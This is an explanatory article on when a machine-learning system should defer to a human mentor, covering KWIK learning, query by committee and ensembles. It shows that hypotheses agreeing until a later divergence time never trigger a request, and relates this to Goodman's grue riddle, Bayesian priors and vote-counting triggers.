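# What disagreement-based deference misses: hypotheses that agree now and diverge later

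## How disagreement decides when a learner asks for help

Disagreement-based deference is a way for a machine-learning system to decide when to act alone and when to ask a human. The system keeps several candidate rules that all fit its past data, compares their predictions for the current case, and asks only if they differ. Researchers have worked on the idea since about 1990, at first to reduce the cost of labelling data and later as a safety measure for systems whose mistakes could be expensive or irreversible. The method is appealing because when all the candidates agree, the answer is the same whichever of them is right. However, it doesn't detect when candidates that agree on today's case may give very different answers next year.

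At each step, the *agent* (or *learner*, where the task is only prediction) receives an input and must produce an output, such as a label for a photograph or an action. The *mentor* is the human, or other trusted policy, that answers the agent's requests for help or takes over a decision. A *deference trigger* is the rule the agent uses at each step to decide whether to act itself or ask the mentor. A *hypothesis* is a rule for predicting every output, either from the input alone or from the whole history so far. The learner starts with a fixed class of hypotheses, H, and those that fit all the data so far are the *consistent hypotheses*, called the "version space" in the older literature. A *disagreement trigger* fires only when consistent hypotheses, or a sample of them, predict different outputs for the current input. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true rule is in H.

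### The tank classifier

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2016, motivates the problem with a parable. The US army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It does so well with so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that all the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, and that the network had learned to measure brightness.

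This story is only a parable. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls it a fable and tells a different version, with photographs of a field with and without hidden tanks. But the failure it describes does happen. Taylor and colleagues pass on a story from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had trained a classifier to recognize types of bug on microscope slides. The classifier was remarkably accurate because it relied on the size of the air bubbles in the slides, which differed between types of bug because the lab had made their slides on different days.

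The tank classifier should detect the gap in its training set (no Soviet tanks under cloud, no American tanks in sunshine) and ask for help. Taylor and colleagues call this problem "inductive ambiguity identification", a name they take from an earlier MIRI agenda. The learner has to find the cases that the training data leave badly underdetermined, and query the user only when necessary. Limiting the queries matters as much as finding the ambiguous cases, because a classifier that asked about every photograph would be safe but useless.

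Suppose a classifier learns to recognize Soviet tanks from photographs in which every Soviet tank is in a bright picture and every American tank is in a dark one. "Soviet if the tank is of a Soviet type" and "Soviet if the picture is bright" both fit every training photograph, so rechecking the training set cannot separate these hypotheses. A bright picture of an American tank can separate them because they predict different labels for it, and the classifier should then stop and ask. On a bright picture of a Soviet tank, they predict the same label, so the classifier goes ahead, still with no basis for preferring one hypothesis over the other.

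### KWIK learning

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, gave the disagreement trigger its cleanest setting, which they abbreviated to KWIK. Their motivation came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and so influences what data it receives next. Guarantees that assume a fixed source of random inputs do not survive this. (Taylor and colleagues make the same point with the tanks: once the classifier is in service, the Soviets may start to disguise theirs.) KWIK learning therefore assumes nothing about where the inputs come from. A run goes as follows:

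1. The learner and its environment both know the class H, an accuracy ε and a permitted failure probability δ.
2. The environment picks the true rule h* from H. The choice may be adversarial.
3. At each step the environment picks an input x, which may again be the worst one possible for the learner.
4. The learner outputs either a prediction or the symbol ⊥, which stands for "I don't know".
5. A prediction must lie within ε of the true value h*(x). A single miss makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must not exceed δ.
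6. After a ⊥ the learner observes the true value, or a noisy reading of it. The number of ⊥s over the whole run must stay under a bound B(ε, δ), ideally one that grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

In the language of deference, ⊥ is the request and the mentor supplies the label.

KWIK learning is stricter about errors than two older frameworks. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner gets labels for an initial batch of random inputs and must then do well on further inputs from the same source. In mistake-bound learning, an adversary may choose the inputs, and the learner must answer every time but may make a limited number of errors. In KWIK learning, an adversary may also choose the inputs, but the learner may not make errors and can instead ask for help a limited number of times. This seems the right choice for systems in which one error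 could be a catastrophe, and Taylor and colleagues cite KWIK as a precedent for the kind of guarantee they want, in which the system eventually makes no significant mistakes.

For a finite class H and noise-free labels, Li and colleagues give a short algorithm called the *enumeration algorithm*. The learner keeps a list of the consistent hypotheses, starting with all of H. When an input x arrives, the learner computes what each hypothesis on the list predicts for x and collects the distinct predictions.

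- If there is exactly one, the learner outputs it.
- If there are several, the learner outputs ⊥, receives the true label, and deletes every hypothesis that predicted anything else.
- If there are none, the list has run out, which can happen only if the true rule was never in H.

Under realizability, this learner never makes a mistake. The true rule h* starts on the list and stays there, because every label comes from h*. So whenever all the rules on the list agree, they agree with h*.

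The learner makes at most |H| − 1 requests, whatever inputs arrive and in whatever order. It asks for help only when the hypotheses on its list make at least two different predictions for x. The label can match at most one of those predictions, so each request removes at least one hypothesis. The list starts with |H| hypotheses and always keeps h*, so at most |H| − 1 can be removed.

The learner doesn't ask for help with an input when all the consistent hypotheses predict the same label. If one of those hypotheses is true, the correct label will match their prediction and rule none of them out, so asking would teach the learner nothing.

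Li and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a bar that has n regular patrons. A fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is there and another, the peacemaker, is not. The owner wants to predict from who turns up each night whether there will be a fight. There are n candidates for instigator and, for each, n − 1 for peacemaker, which makes n(n − 1) hypotheses and at most n(n − 1) − 1 requests. A learner that only memorized past nights might need a label for each of the 2^n possible groups. With 20 patrons, the algorithm makes at most 379 requests, and there are more than a million possible groups.

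With three patrons, Ada, Ben and Cleo, there are six hypotheses about who is the instigator and who is the peacemaker. On the first night all three turn up. The peacemaker must be present, so every hypothesis predicts peace, and the learner answers "no fight" without knowing anyone's role. The next night Ada comes alone. The two hypotheses with Ada as instigator predict a fight and the other four do not, so the learner asks for help. There is no fight, and four hypotheses remain. Then Ada and Ben come together. Only one of the four hypotheses predicts a fight, the one in which Ben is the instigator and Cleo, who is absent, is the peacemaker. The learner asks again, and a fight breaks out, which leaves only that hypothesis. The learner has made two requests, three fewer than the bound of five.

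H can also be infinite, provided the learner can check whether the consistent hypotheses agree without listing them. Li and colleagues open with a small network of routes in which the cost of each stretch is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. A learner takes the middle route, which costs 13, and finds that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. If it then fits a single set of weights to these data, a natural choice is 1, 1 and 1, which gives an estimate of 14 for both the other routes. The learner therefore stays on the middle route for ever, although the top route costs only 12.

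A KWIK learner works out which costs the data determine. A stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 under every set of weights that fits the data. A stretch with features (0, 0, 1) could cost anything, and the top route contains one, so the learner should try that route. One trip along it determines all three weights. With d features, such a learner can take a wrong route at most d times.

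Another of their examples more closely resembles the problem with disagreement triggers. The unknown is a point c in the plane, and the label for an input x is the distance from x to c. Two labels place c on two circles, which generally cross at two points, and the learner cannot tell which of these is c. Both candidates are equally far from any x on the line through the first two inputs, so the learner answers correctly there without asking for help. An input off that line prompts a third and final request. If every input stays on the line, the learner never finds out which candidate is right. It still meets the standard of KWIK learning, since every prediction was accurate.

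### What the requests cost

Few classes can be learned with as few requests for help as the bar example. A conjunction is a rule such as "x1 and x4 and x7", which is true when all the variables it names are true. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "false" when in doubt and learn any conjunction of n variables with at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues note that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) requests.

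The number is so large because of the inputs in which exactly half of the variables are true. For each such input, the conjunction of all of its true variables is true on that input and false on the others of this kind. So however many of these inputs have been labeled "false", the consistent hypotheses still disagree on a new one, because the conjunction of its true variables predicts "true" and the conjunction of all n variables predicts "false". With 20 variables there are 184,756 such inputs, and an adversary can make the learner ask about every one, while the guessing learner makes at most 21 mistakes.

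Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give a simpler example in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, where each hypothesis labels exactly one string of n bits positive and all the others negative. A learner that always guesses "negative" makes at most one mistake. The KWIK learner may have to ask 2^n − 1 times, because each answer may eliminate only the one hypothesis that predicted "positive". The enumeration bound is therefore exact for this class, and the paper shows that the same holds for any class in which every group of two or more hypotheses has an input on which exactly one of them disagrees with the rest.

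Their remedy is to permit a few mistakes. With one permitted, the learner goes with the majority when fewer than √|H| hypotheses dissent, and asks otherwise. Each request then eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, so there can be at most √|H| requests before the mistake. The mistake eliminates the whole majority and leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, which the learner can resolve by ordinary enumeration. The total is at most 2√|H| requests, or 2,000 for a class of a million hypotheses instead of 999,999. With k mistakes permitted, the limit is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). Whether the reduction in requests justifies the mistakes depends on how much harm a mistake does, and in the settings that worry Taylor and colleagues, even one may be unacceptable.

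Noise also makes the learner ask for help more often, because a single noisy label can't refute a hypothesis. To estimate the bias of a coin to within ε, with failure probability δ, Li and colleagues' learner outputs ⊥ for (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) flips before it makes a prediction. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 738 flips. With many hypotheses and noisy labels, the learner has to score hypotheses instead of deleting them. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a version with 100 experts, each of which gives a probability for the answer to a question. If the predictions of all the experts that have done well so far are within ε of each other, the learner outputs one of them. Otherwise it asks for the answer and rewards or penalizes the experts accordingly.

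All of these guarantees need realizability. If the true rule is outside H, the consistent hypotheses can agree and be wrong, and the learner won't ask for help. The true rule is normally outside H for anything that acts in the real world. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the write-up of a MIRI talk, gives the reason that hypotheses have to fit inside the learner and the universe does not. Li and colleagues left learning without realizability as an open problem. Taylor and colleagues mention a later extension of KWIK that handles some violations of realizability, but it may need a number of labels exponential in the dimension even when the hypotheses are linear.

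*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops the realizability assumption and allows arbitrary labels. Even intervals on a line are impossible to learn with abstention when an adversary chooses every input, so Montasser assumes that some inputs are drawn at random from an unknown distribution and an adversary inserts the others. The learner never finds out which are which. It can abstain freely on the inserted inputs but is penalized for abstaining on the random ones. For classes with suitable structure, such as linear classifiers, the algorithm can keep both its unnecessary abstentions and its errors beyond those of the best hypothesis in the class to roughly T^(2/3) over T rounds.

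This guarantee is much weaker than "no errors", but the condition for abstaining has changed less. Montasser's algorithm uses pairs of functions that bound hypotheses from below and above. Each round, it draws one pair at random and abstains if the two functions differ on the current input.

### Query by committee

For most interesting hypothesis classes, nobody can list all the consistent hypotheses, so query by committee uses a sample of them. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed the method in *Query by Committee* in 1992 to save money by learning from fewer labels, not to improve safety. Their learner trains an even number of "students" on the same labelled data, each a random draw from the consistent hypotheses. It then looks for an input that half of the students classify as positive and half as negative, and asks the teacher to label it.

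The reasoning comes from information theory. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit when the learner considers both answers equally likely, meaning that the input divides the consistent hypotheses into two groups of equal weight. An evenly split committee suggests that the input comes close to doing this, and an even split in a larger committee is stronger evidence.

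Seung and colleagues test querying by disagreement on the game of high-low, in which the teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1 and answers "higher" or "lower". After some rounds, the secret lies in a small gap between the highest number known to be too low and the lowest known to be too high. Most random questions fall outside this gap and teach the learner nothing, so the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of labels. A question on which two students differ always falls inside the gap, and the error shrinks exponentially.

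Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a committee of two hypotheses, the smallest possible. For each unlabelled input in a random stream, the learner randomly draws two hypotheses consistent with the labels seen so far and compares their predictions. If the predictions match, it discards the input. Otherwise it asks for the label and removes the hypotheses that contradict it. After enough consecutive discards, the learner stops asking for labels and predicts with a random consistent hypothesis.

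Freund and colleagues prove that for certain geometric classes, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs the learner looks through. The proof assumes noise-free labels, inputs from one fixed distribution, and a true rule drawn from a prior the learner knows. The argument works because the queries stay informative. For one of these classes, they prove that each query yields more than 0.67 bits on average, regardless of the number of dimensions.

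One reason for a learner to wait for a suitable input, rather than construct the most informative question itself, is that a human may be unable to answer a constructed question. Freund and colleagues describe two researchers who let an algorithm compose its own queries about handwritten characters. Many of the images it produced contained no recognizable character, so the human could not give a sensible answer. Asking only about inputs that turn up avoids this problem, but it also limits the learner's questions to whatever the stream delivers.

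A learner that samples a few hypotheses can miss a disagreement it would find by checking all of them. Suppose that a fraction F of the consistent hypotheses, weighted by the prior, predicts "positive" for some input, and the rest predict "negative". Two random draws differ with probability 2F(1 − F), which is one half for an even split. If the minority has 1% of the weight, the probability is just under 2%, and even in a committee of ten, the chance that at least one member dissents is below 10%. The enumeration algorithm would be certain to ask for help on this input. Ignoring tiny minorities is sensible for a learner that wants to save labels, since a label would probably only confirm the majority. But it is unsafe for an agent that must not err, because the true rule may be in the minority.

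Query by committee needs only one change to become a deference trigger. When the members agree, the agent acts on their common prediction instead of discarding the input. This is a small change in the code, but it makes overlooking a disagreement much more serious, because the agent may now take a wrong action rather than just miss one chance to learn.

### Ensembles

With large modern neural networks, nobody can even draw exactly at random from all the weight settings that fit the data. Designers usually substitute an *ensemble*, which is several models trained on the same task, and use the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. They might train five networks from different random starting weights, or on different subsets of the data. The slides in the MIRI talk illustrate the idea with four positive and four negative points in a plane. Four different boundaries all separate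 the points correctly, and when a new point lands between the boundaries, the system asks for help.

A single network would take less compute than several, and it also outputs a probability. But Taylor and colleagues point out that neural networks are notoriously overconfident, so one that has learned to tell tanks apart by brightness may well put 99% on the wrong kind of tank. The hope is that several networks will at least be overconfident about different answers.

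Three scores are commonly used to measure the spread across M models. Let p_i be the probability that model i assigns to the label "positive" for the current input.

- The *vote split* counts how many models favour each label. The score is the share of models outside the majority.
- The *variance* is the average of (p_i − p̄)², where p̄ is the mean of the M probabilities.
- The *mutual information* is H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_i). Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability p (and has nothing to do with the class H). This is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the models taken singly.

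The scores can come apart, as some invented ensembles of four models show:

| Probabilities of "positive" | Votes | Variance | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 4–0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 2–2 | 0.0025 | 0.007 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 3–1 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 2–2 | 0.24 | 0.92 |

When the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the vote is as divided as it can be, though the models hardly differ. Variance and mutual information both reflect how small the difference is. When all four models output 0.60, every score is zero, even though each model is far from certain. This is deliberate, because mutual information separates doubt about the outcome, as with a coin toss, from doubt about which model is right, and a mentor can reduce only the second. If every model is certain and outputs just 0 or 1, the subtracted term in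 mutual information is zero, leaving the entropy of the vote, which Freund and colleagues use to measure the information in a query.

The learner then asks for help when the chosen score exceeds a threshold that the designer sets. The ε in Arbital's rule for the 100 experts is such a threshold, applied to the widest gap between any two of them. Lowering the threshold reduces risk but leads to more requests. There is no counterpart of the |H| − 1 bound for choosing the right value, and no theorem guarantees that a unanimous ensemble is correct. Five networks are a very small sample from an enormous class, and they may share an error because they learned from the same data by the same method.

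### The form all three share

The three methods offer quite different guarantees, but they decide when to ask for help in the same way. Let V be the set representing the surviving hypotheses: all of them in KWIK enumeration, a random sample of them in query by committee, or the trained models in an ensemble. When an input x arrives, the learner computes h(x) for each h in V. It asks if these values differ, or differ by more than a threshold, and otherwise it acts.

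Past data determine which hypotheses are in V, but the learner decides whether to ask for help based only on what those hypotheses predict for x. It ignores what they would predict for later inputs, so it doesn't notice that two hypotheses will diverge until it reaches an input on which they do. For a learner that only labels photographs, one after another, the predictions for the current photograph seem to be all that should count. If both hypotheses about tanks give the right label for this picture, the learner labels it correctly whichever one it uses.

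Arbital's entry on ambiguous inductions raises a concern about this general kind of querying. A tank classifier that has learned to rely on brightness might ask its user about meaningless fields of pixels at middling levels of light. The user answers "not a tank" each time, and the classifier learns very precisely how bright a picture must be. The goal is for it to detect that more than one plausible concept fits the training set. A disagreement trigger partly achieves this if "type of tank" is among the hypotheses and the classifier receives an input on which that hypothesis and brightness give different answers.

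Taylor and colleagues write that active learning and KWIK represent ambiguity as disagreement among specific hypotheses that have done well in the past, and that "this is not the only way" to represent it. They sketch an alternative system with a single joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. Such a system would be uncertain only about answers, including how the answer to one question bears on the answer to another, and would have no separate uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. Full realizability could then be replaced by a milder condition, a "grain of truth", which requires only that the system's distribution be a mixture that contains a good one. In MIRI's version, the system must assign anything likely under the good distribution at least 1/k of its probability there, for some fixed k. Reasoning with a full joint distribution is intractable,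 so the approach would depend on good approximations. At the time of the talk, MIRI had only initial results, for simple cases such as online supervised learning.

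## Why hypotheses that agree until later never trigger a request

Suppose two of a learner's consistent hypotheses predict the same output for every input until next March, then start to disagree. Before March, this pair cannot set off a disagreement trigger. Until then, the learner will ask for help on exactly the same days as it would if it had never considered the second hypothesis.

The *divergence time* T of two hypotheses h and h′ is the first step t at which their predictions h(x_t) and h′(x_t) differ, where x_t is the input actually received at step t. A hypothesis's prediction may also depend on the date or on earlier inputs. T depends on the inputs, so the same pair may diverge at step 3 in one run and never in another.

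### The claim and its proof

Take two learners that receive the same inputs and have the same mentor. One starts with a class H that contains both h and h′. The other starts with H minus h′ and is otherwise identical. Assume two things about how they work:

1. Whether a learner asks, and what it outputs if it doesn't, depends only on the set of distinct predictions that its surviving hypotheses make for the current input.
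2. When a learner asks, the mentor gives the correct output for the current input, and the learner deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

Then at every step before T, the two learners either both ask or both act, and when they act, they give the same output.

We prove by induction that the smaller learner's list equals the larger learner's list without h′, and that h′ is on the larger list only if h is too. Both claims are true at the start. Suppose they are true when x_t arrives, with t < T.

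- *Same prediction set.* If h′ is on the larger list, then so is h, and h(x_t) = h′(x_t) because t comes before T. Striking out h′ therefore removes no value from the set. If h′ is not on the list, the two lists are identical anyway.
- *Same decision.* Both learners apply the same rule to the same set.
- *Same label.* If they ask, the mentor labels x_t, and the label doesn't depend on which hypotheses a learner has in mind.
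- *Same update.* Both learners delete the hypotheses that predicted something else. Since h and h′ made the same prediction, either both survive or neither does. The statement is therefore still true at step t + 1.

If the learners act instead of asking, they delete nothing and the statement carries over unchanged.

This holds even if neither h nor h′ is true. If h′ is the true rule, every label before T also fits h. Requests that other hypotheses cause before T don't distinguish h from h′ either, because each of the mentor's answers fits both or rules out both. At step T, if neither has been ruled out, the prediction set contains at least two values and the larger learner asks.

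The argument also covers learners whose outputs affect what they see next, as in reinforcement learning. The two learners have acted identically up to step t, so the same environment will send them the same next input. In the KWIK protocol, the environment has access to H when it chooses inputs, so an adversary that finds h′ in the class might send a separating input sooner than it otherwise would. T then comes earlier, and the claim holds up to that point. An agent that used h′ to plan several steps ahead could behave differently before T, but this would violate the first assumption, because its behaviour would no longer depend only on current predictions.

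The same proof works if a designer deletes many hypotheses at once, provided that each deleted hypothesis agrees with a remaining one on every input before T. So a group of hypotheses has the same effect as any one of its members until the inputs separate them. In the bar with three patrons, if Ada, Ben and Cleo all turn up every night, all six hypotheses predict peace every night, so the owner would act the same way after considering only one.

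### Two candidate centres

The problem of the unknown point c in the plane, from Li and colleagues, gives a case that is easy to check by hand. The learner asks for the distance from c to (0, 0) and gets the answer 5, then asks about (6, 0) and gets 5 again. If c = (a, b), the two answers mean that

a² + b² = 25 and (a − 6)² + b² = 25.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 12a − 36 = 0, so a = 3 and b is either 4 or −4. Two candidates remain, (3, 4) and (3, −4). For any input (x, 0) on the horizontal axis, both predict the distance √((x − 3)² + 16). A run might continue like this:

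| Step | Input | Distance from (3, 4) | Distance from (3, −4) | The learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 0) | 4 | 4 | answers 4 |
| 4 | (10, 0) | 8.06 | 8.06 | answers 8.06 |
| 5 | (−2, 0) | 6.40 | 6.40 | answers 6.40 |
| 6 | (3, 1) | 3 | 5 | asks |

The divergence time is 6, and the answer at that step identifies c.

On the axis, every possible centre (a, b) agrees with its mirror image (a, −b). A learner that considered only centres on or above the axis would therefore have asked the same two questions and given the same three answers. The two learners first differ at step 6, where the restricted learner answers 3 without asking. If the true centre is (3, −4), that answer is wrong by 2.

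Li and colleagues count the behaviour on the axis as a merit, since the learner can give valid answers before it has learned the whole function. The two candidates are also only 8 apart, so their predictions can never differ by more than 8. Other pairs have no such limit. Li and colleagues also describe a learner with two kinds of rule for numbers, the distance |x − c| from an unknown point c and a straight line. After it learns that 2 gives 2 and 8 gives 4, the only distance rule that fits is |x − 4| and the only line is x/3 + 4/3. These rules agree only at 2 and 8. In their example the next input is 1, for which the predictions are 3 and 5/3, so the learner requests the correct output. If the inputs had kept alternating between 2 and 8, the disagreement would never have triggered a request, even though the two rules predict 96 and about 35 for an input of 100.

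### Green and grue

The best-known pair of this kind comes from philosophy. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked why some generalizations gain support from their instances and others don't, a problem he called the new riddle of induction. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time t and found them all green. These observations seem to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman then introduces the word "grue", which applies to things examined before t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalization implies that the next emerald examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be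 blue. Goodman later pointed out that the second could be true without any emerald changing colour, if people happened to examine all the green ones before t.

For a learner that predicts the colours of emeralds, the divergence time T is the time of the first emerald at or after t. Before T, the two rules cause no request. At T, an enumeration learner with both rules in its class requests a label, and that one label is enough to rule one of them out. The learner never has to decide which generalization the recorded observations support, which is the part of the riddle that has occupied philosophers.

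However, t was arbitrary, and there is a different "grue" for every date. Suppose the learner will see n emeralds, one per step, and its class contains "always green" and, for each step, the rule "green before this step and blue from it on". If all the emeralds are green, the learner asks about every one of them, because at each step exactly one surviving rule predicts blue, and the label refutes only that rule. This makes n requests for n + 1 hypotheses, the most the enumeration algorithm can make. If the designer includes only "always green", the learner makes no requests, even if the emeralds turn blue.

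So a designer who wants something in between needs a reason to treat "green" differently from "grue". Goodman argued that the mention of a time in the definition of "grue" isn't such a reason, because whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words are basic. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to all others if they are green. Someone whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word that mentions a time. The two sets of definitions are symmetrical, so the form of the words gives no reason to prefer one language for prediction.

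Goodman's answer was that "green" is better *entrenched*: people have based many more predictions on "green", and on words that cover the same things, than on "grue". When two hypotheses conflict and have the same record of success, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. This is a fairly good description of what people do, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it makes good induction depend on which language people happen to have used. Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) proposes a different answer and reports that no solution is widely accepted 70 years after Goodman's book.

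A designer could apply entrenchment to a learner by removing overridden hypotheses from the class or by keeping them with a low weight. If they are removed, the learner won't make a request even at T. It will predict "green", and if the emeralds are grue, realizability will have failed without any warning. If they are kept, the effect depends on whether the trigger uses the weights. The enumeration algorithm doesn't use them, so it still makes a request for every emerald. A learner that draws hypotheses according to their weights, as in query by committee, will make fewer requests.

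### What evidence does to the weights

Evidence from before T can't change how much weight h′ has relative to h. For data D, Bayes' theorem gives

P(h | D) / P(h′ | D) = [P(h) / P(h′)] × [P(D | h) / P(D | h′)].

The last factor is the ratio of the *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the data under the two hypotheses. If h and h′ have made the same predictions so far, with the same probabilities for uncertain outcomes, this ratio is exactly 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, however many observations D contains.

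In *No Model, No Inference*, Sober applies this to the emeralds. "All green" and "all grue" both imply that the emeralds examined so far are green, so both have a likelihood of 1. Observing green emeralds makes both more probable. If one is more probable than the other afterwards, it was already more probable before anyone looked at an emerald.

Neth's *Random Emeralds* illustrates this with four emeralds, each green or blue. The prior gives equal probability to every number of green emeralds, from zero to four, and, for any given number, to every order. "All four green" then has probability 1/5. "Two green, then two blue" has probability 1/30, because it is one of six ways to order two green and two blue emeralds. After the first two emeralds turn out to be green, Bayes' theorem raises these probabilities to 3/5 and 1/10. Both have tripled, so the odds between the two hypotheses are still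 six to one.

How likely the learner is to defer at T depends on how much weight h′ still has. Suppose h′ has a weight of 0.001, and all the other surviving hypotheses agree with h. A committee of two random draws then disagrees with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.2%, so the learner almost certainly doesn't request a label at T. It keeps acting on "green", and since it sees labels only when it requests them, nothing corrects it. On average, it processes about 500 emeralds before the committee disagrees.

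A prior that spreads its weight over many dates does better. Suppose "always green" has a weight of one half, and each of the next 500 days has a weight of 0.001 as the day of the switch. The learner examines one emerald a day. When it doesn't ask, it sees no label and can't rule out a switch that day. The weight of the rules that now predict "blue" therefore grows by 0.001 a day until the committee disagrees and the learner asks. If the answer is "green", it rules out every switch up to that day, and the weight starts to build again. With these numbers, the learner at first asks about once in 28 days, compared with every day under enumeration. If the colour does change, the learner will usually find out within a few weeks. Each switching rule has no influence before its own date, as the claim requires, so the questions come only from rules whose dates have passed.

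### Where the prior could come from

The schedule of questions in this example depends entirely on the weight of 0.001, which can't be derived from the data. A popular way to set such weights is to favour simple hypotheses. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, describes the most general version, a prior devised by Ray Solomonoff. Its hypotheses are computer programs that print a sequence of observations, and a program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A program that prints "green" for ever can be very short. One that prints "green" 1,000 times and then "blue" has to contain the number 1,000, which takes about ten bits, so its weight is about a thousand times smaller.

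*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) considers whether such a prior could answer Goodman's riddle and raises the objection that simplicity depends on the language. If "grue" and "bleen" are basic terms, the grue program is shorter. Hutter notes that switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, but a constant of ten bits is enough to cancel a factor of a thousand in the odds. Defenders reply that all priors of this kind can be proved to converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. That helps somewhat in the long run, but not with a particular pair of hypotheses before they diverge, because no data from that period can change the odds between them.

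Neth offers a reason, independent of language, to give "grue" a low prior. Suppose we examine emeralds in random order, and that an emerald's colour carries no information about when we will examine it. Then every order of a given number of green and blue emeralds is equally likely. For n emeralds, "the first k are green and the rest are blue" describes only one of these orders, so its prior probability can't exceed 1 divided by the number of ways to choose k things from n. This limit is 1/252 for five green emeralds out of ten and 1/2,118,760 for five out of fifty, while "all green" has no such limit.

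Neth shows that a defender of "grue" can't make the same argument with the words exchanged, because whether an emerald is grue does carry information about when we will examine it. If most emeralds are probably blue, then a grue emerald is probably one we will examine late.

The argument assumes that the emeralds appear in random order, and Neth gives cases where they don't. A shady broker who also sells bets on the colour of the next emerald might choose which ones to show. In a mine where the green emeralds are lighter and lie closer to the surface, the blue ones would come later. KWIK learning allows for cases like the broker's because it lets an adversary choose every input, so guarantees in that setting can't rely on random order. The assumption is equally doubtful for an agent whose surroundings change over time, and late divergence is a practical concern for such an agent.

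A learner has to make some such assumptions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who considers every possible sequence of colours for the next 101 ravens, each black or white, equally likely. After seeing 100 black ravens, this person still thinks the last one is equally likely to be black or white. A committee drawn from this prior would disagree about half of all ravens, however many the learner had seen. Schwarz also describes a prior that strongly favours 100 black ravens followed by a white one. It breaks no rule of probability, yet after 100 black ravens it leads to confidence that the next will be white. Avni (2024) observes that subjective Bayesians, who put few constraints on priors, arguably have to accept that someone could rationally predict grue emeralds. Sober thinks we prefer "green" because we hold substantive theories about the world, for example that emeralds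 share a physical structure that determines their colour. This suggests that a learner's prior on late changes should come from knowledge of how the process works, if the designer has any.

### Hypotheses that nearly agree

The odds stay fixed only if the predictions before T are exactly equal. If h gives an event a probability of 0.50 and h′ gives it 0.55, enough labels would favour one over the other. But a learner that requests labels only when the disagreement is large may never get them.

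Li and colleagues' algorithm for noisy labels combines, in the simplest case, two predictors that each estimate the probability of an event. If the two estimates are within the permitted error ε of each other, the algorithm outputs their average without requesting a label. It requests the label only if they are further apart, and then adds each predictor's squared error to a running total. If the estimates always stay within ε of each other, the algorithm therefore never determines which predictor is better. This is acceptable by the KWIK standard, since the average is accurate enough whichever predictor is right.

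Once two such predictors diverge, the algorithm may need many noisy answers to tell which is better. For ε = 0.2 and a permitted failure probability of 0.05, the proof allows for about 819 requests before the algorithm can drop the worse predictor.

### When the trigger counts votes

The proof assumed that the trigger depends only on the set of distinct predictions. This is true of enumeration. It is also true of the rule for 100 experts that Arbital describes, because that rule uses the widest gap between any two predictions, which depends only on which values occur. But a trigger that counts votes also depends on how many hypotheses make each prediction, and the claim is false for such a trigger.

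Suppose a committee of five hypotheses classifies a photograph of a tank. Three vote "Soviet" and two vote "American". The learner asks for help whenever the minority has at least 25% of the votes, so it asks here, where the minority has 40%. The designer, worried about hypotheses that diverge later, adds five that agree with the majority on everything the committee has seen so far, including this photograph, but depart from it at some later date. The vote becomes 8–2, the minority's share falls to 20%, and the learner labels the photograph "Soviet" without asking.

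Adding members to cover more possible futures therefore makes the learner less likely to ask for help before T, even though nothing has weakened the case for "American". If the two dissenters are right, the learner makes a mistake that it would have avoided with the smaller committee.

Other common scores behave the same way. If every member is certain of its answer, going from a 3–2 vote to 8–2 reduces the variance from 0.24 to 0.16 and the mutual information from 0.97 to 0.72 bits. A threshold between the old and new values would suppress the request. Adding members can also trigger a request. In a 4–1 vote, the minority has 20% and the learner doesn't ask, but three extra members that agree with the dissenter for now would make it 4–4. Whether the learner asks therefore depends on how many variants of each rule the designer happened to include.

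One way to avoid this is to count each distinct prediction once, as enumeration does, but a single hypothesis with an unusual prediction can then force a request. The other is to make variants share a weight. If h has weight w, the designer replaces it with h and h′, whose weights add up to w. Before T, both make the same predictions, so each piece of evidence multiplies their weights by the same factor, and their combined weight stays equal to the weight h would have had alone. The weighted vote is therefore unchanged at every step up to T.

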